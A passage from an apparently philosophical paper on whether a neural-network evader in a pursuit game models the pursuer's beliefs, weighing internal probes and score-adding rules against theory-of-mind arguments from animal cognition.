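| Internal test | An estimate that the evader holds but does not use | b at the moment of choice, and the network's activity | The edit may create a state that never occurs in play |

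Only the internal test could detect an evader that estimates b correctly and still chooses badly. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) calls behaviour an unreliable proxy for the quality of social reasoning, because a player who knows the best strategy may still act out of emotion or habit. Similarly, an evader trained mostly on history A might strongly tend to move, whatever its estimate of b.

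In the internal test, the probe might be measuring how dangerous L is rather than what the pursuer believes, because b is also the probability that the original pursuer will search L. The contrary pursuer separates belief from danger. In history A, it believes that the evader is in L but searches L only a tenth of the time, so an estimate of its belief should stay near 0.9, while an estimate of danger should fall to 0.1.

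### Whether a general enough rule is a belief model

Someone could object that these tests pursue a distinction that disappears once a rule is good enough. Consider a rule that gives each piece of evidence a score, adds the scores and moves if the total is above zero. Seeing the crossing counts for ln 9, or about 2.2, and the noise from R for −ln 27, or about −3.3. In history C the total is −1.1, so the evader stays. That total is

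ln(b / (1 − b)),

which is the pursuer's belief in different units. On this view, a rule that tracks all the relevant evidence and weighs it correctly simply is a model of the belief.

Psychologists and philosophers have made similar arguments about animals. Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, treats mind-reading as a special kind of behaviour-reading, because anyone who recognises another's state of mind does so from behaviour and its setting. As Bugnyar and colleagues describe his proposal, an animal represents a mental state when it groups many causes and effects under one internal code. Even the sceptics Penn and Povinelli accepted in 2007 that grouping outwardly different behaviours by the mental state behind them would count as representing mental states. Andrews thinks that some knowledge of behavioural regularities is itself knowledge of mental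 states.

Others doubt that an internal code is enough, or that anyone knows how to test for one. The *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind”* includes a dispute about "registration", roughly a record of where an agent last encountered something. Butterfill and Apperly count it as an internal code of Whiten's kind, while a commentator replies that an animal could track registration itself from outward cues. An evader that stored only where the pursuer last saw it would pass A and B but fail C. In a chapter on causal models of mindreading, Hayley Clatterbuck notes that comparing models by fit and simplicity shows the advantages of including such a code, but not how to test for one.

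The objection is right about the rule that adds scores, provided the evader really computes the total. But whether an evader models beliefs depends on how it arrives at its choice as well as on what it chooses. Another evader could make the same choice in all 243 combinations by looking up each one in a stored list. If the pursuer began to give noises half as much weight, the evader that adds scores could adapt by halving its scores for noises. The evader with the list would have to check its answer for each of the 162 combinations that include a noise, and it would have no running estimate to copy from one history to another.

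Buckner's criterion, adapted from the philosopher Fred Dretske, depends on how an agent's responses change as it learns. An agent represents what another sees, and not just the direction of its gaze, if it can notice its mistakes, pick up new cues and drop misleading ones, and so better track what the other sees. It need not do this perfectly or in every setting. Buckner adds that a chimpanzee has no reason to care about a dominant's line of gaze except as evidence of what the dominant sees. By contrast, effort is unpleasant in itself, so a chimpanzee that chooses stones by the effort of lifting them may not represent their weight.

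The fact that a screen was up is also useful to an evader only for predicting what the pursuer will do. But the learning part of Buckner's criterion is awkward to apply to trained networks. During training, an external algorithm corrects the weights whenever a cue leads to capture, whether or not the evader can recognise its own mistakes. Once researchers freeze the weights, the evader can revise its use of cues only through its memory during play. The contrary pursuer would therefore test Buckner's criterion better if the evader had to adapt to that pursuer with frozen weights.
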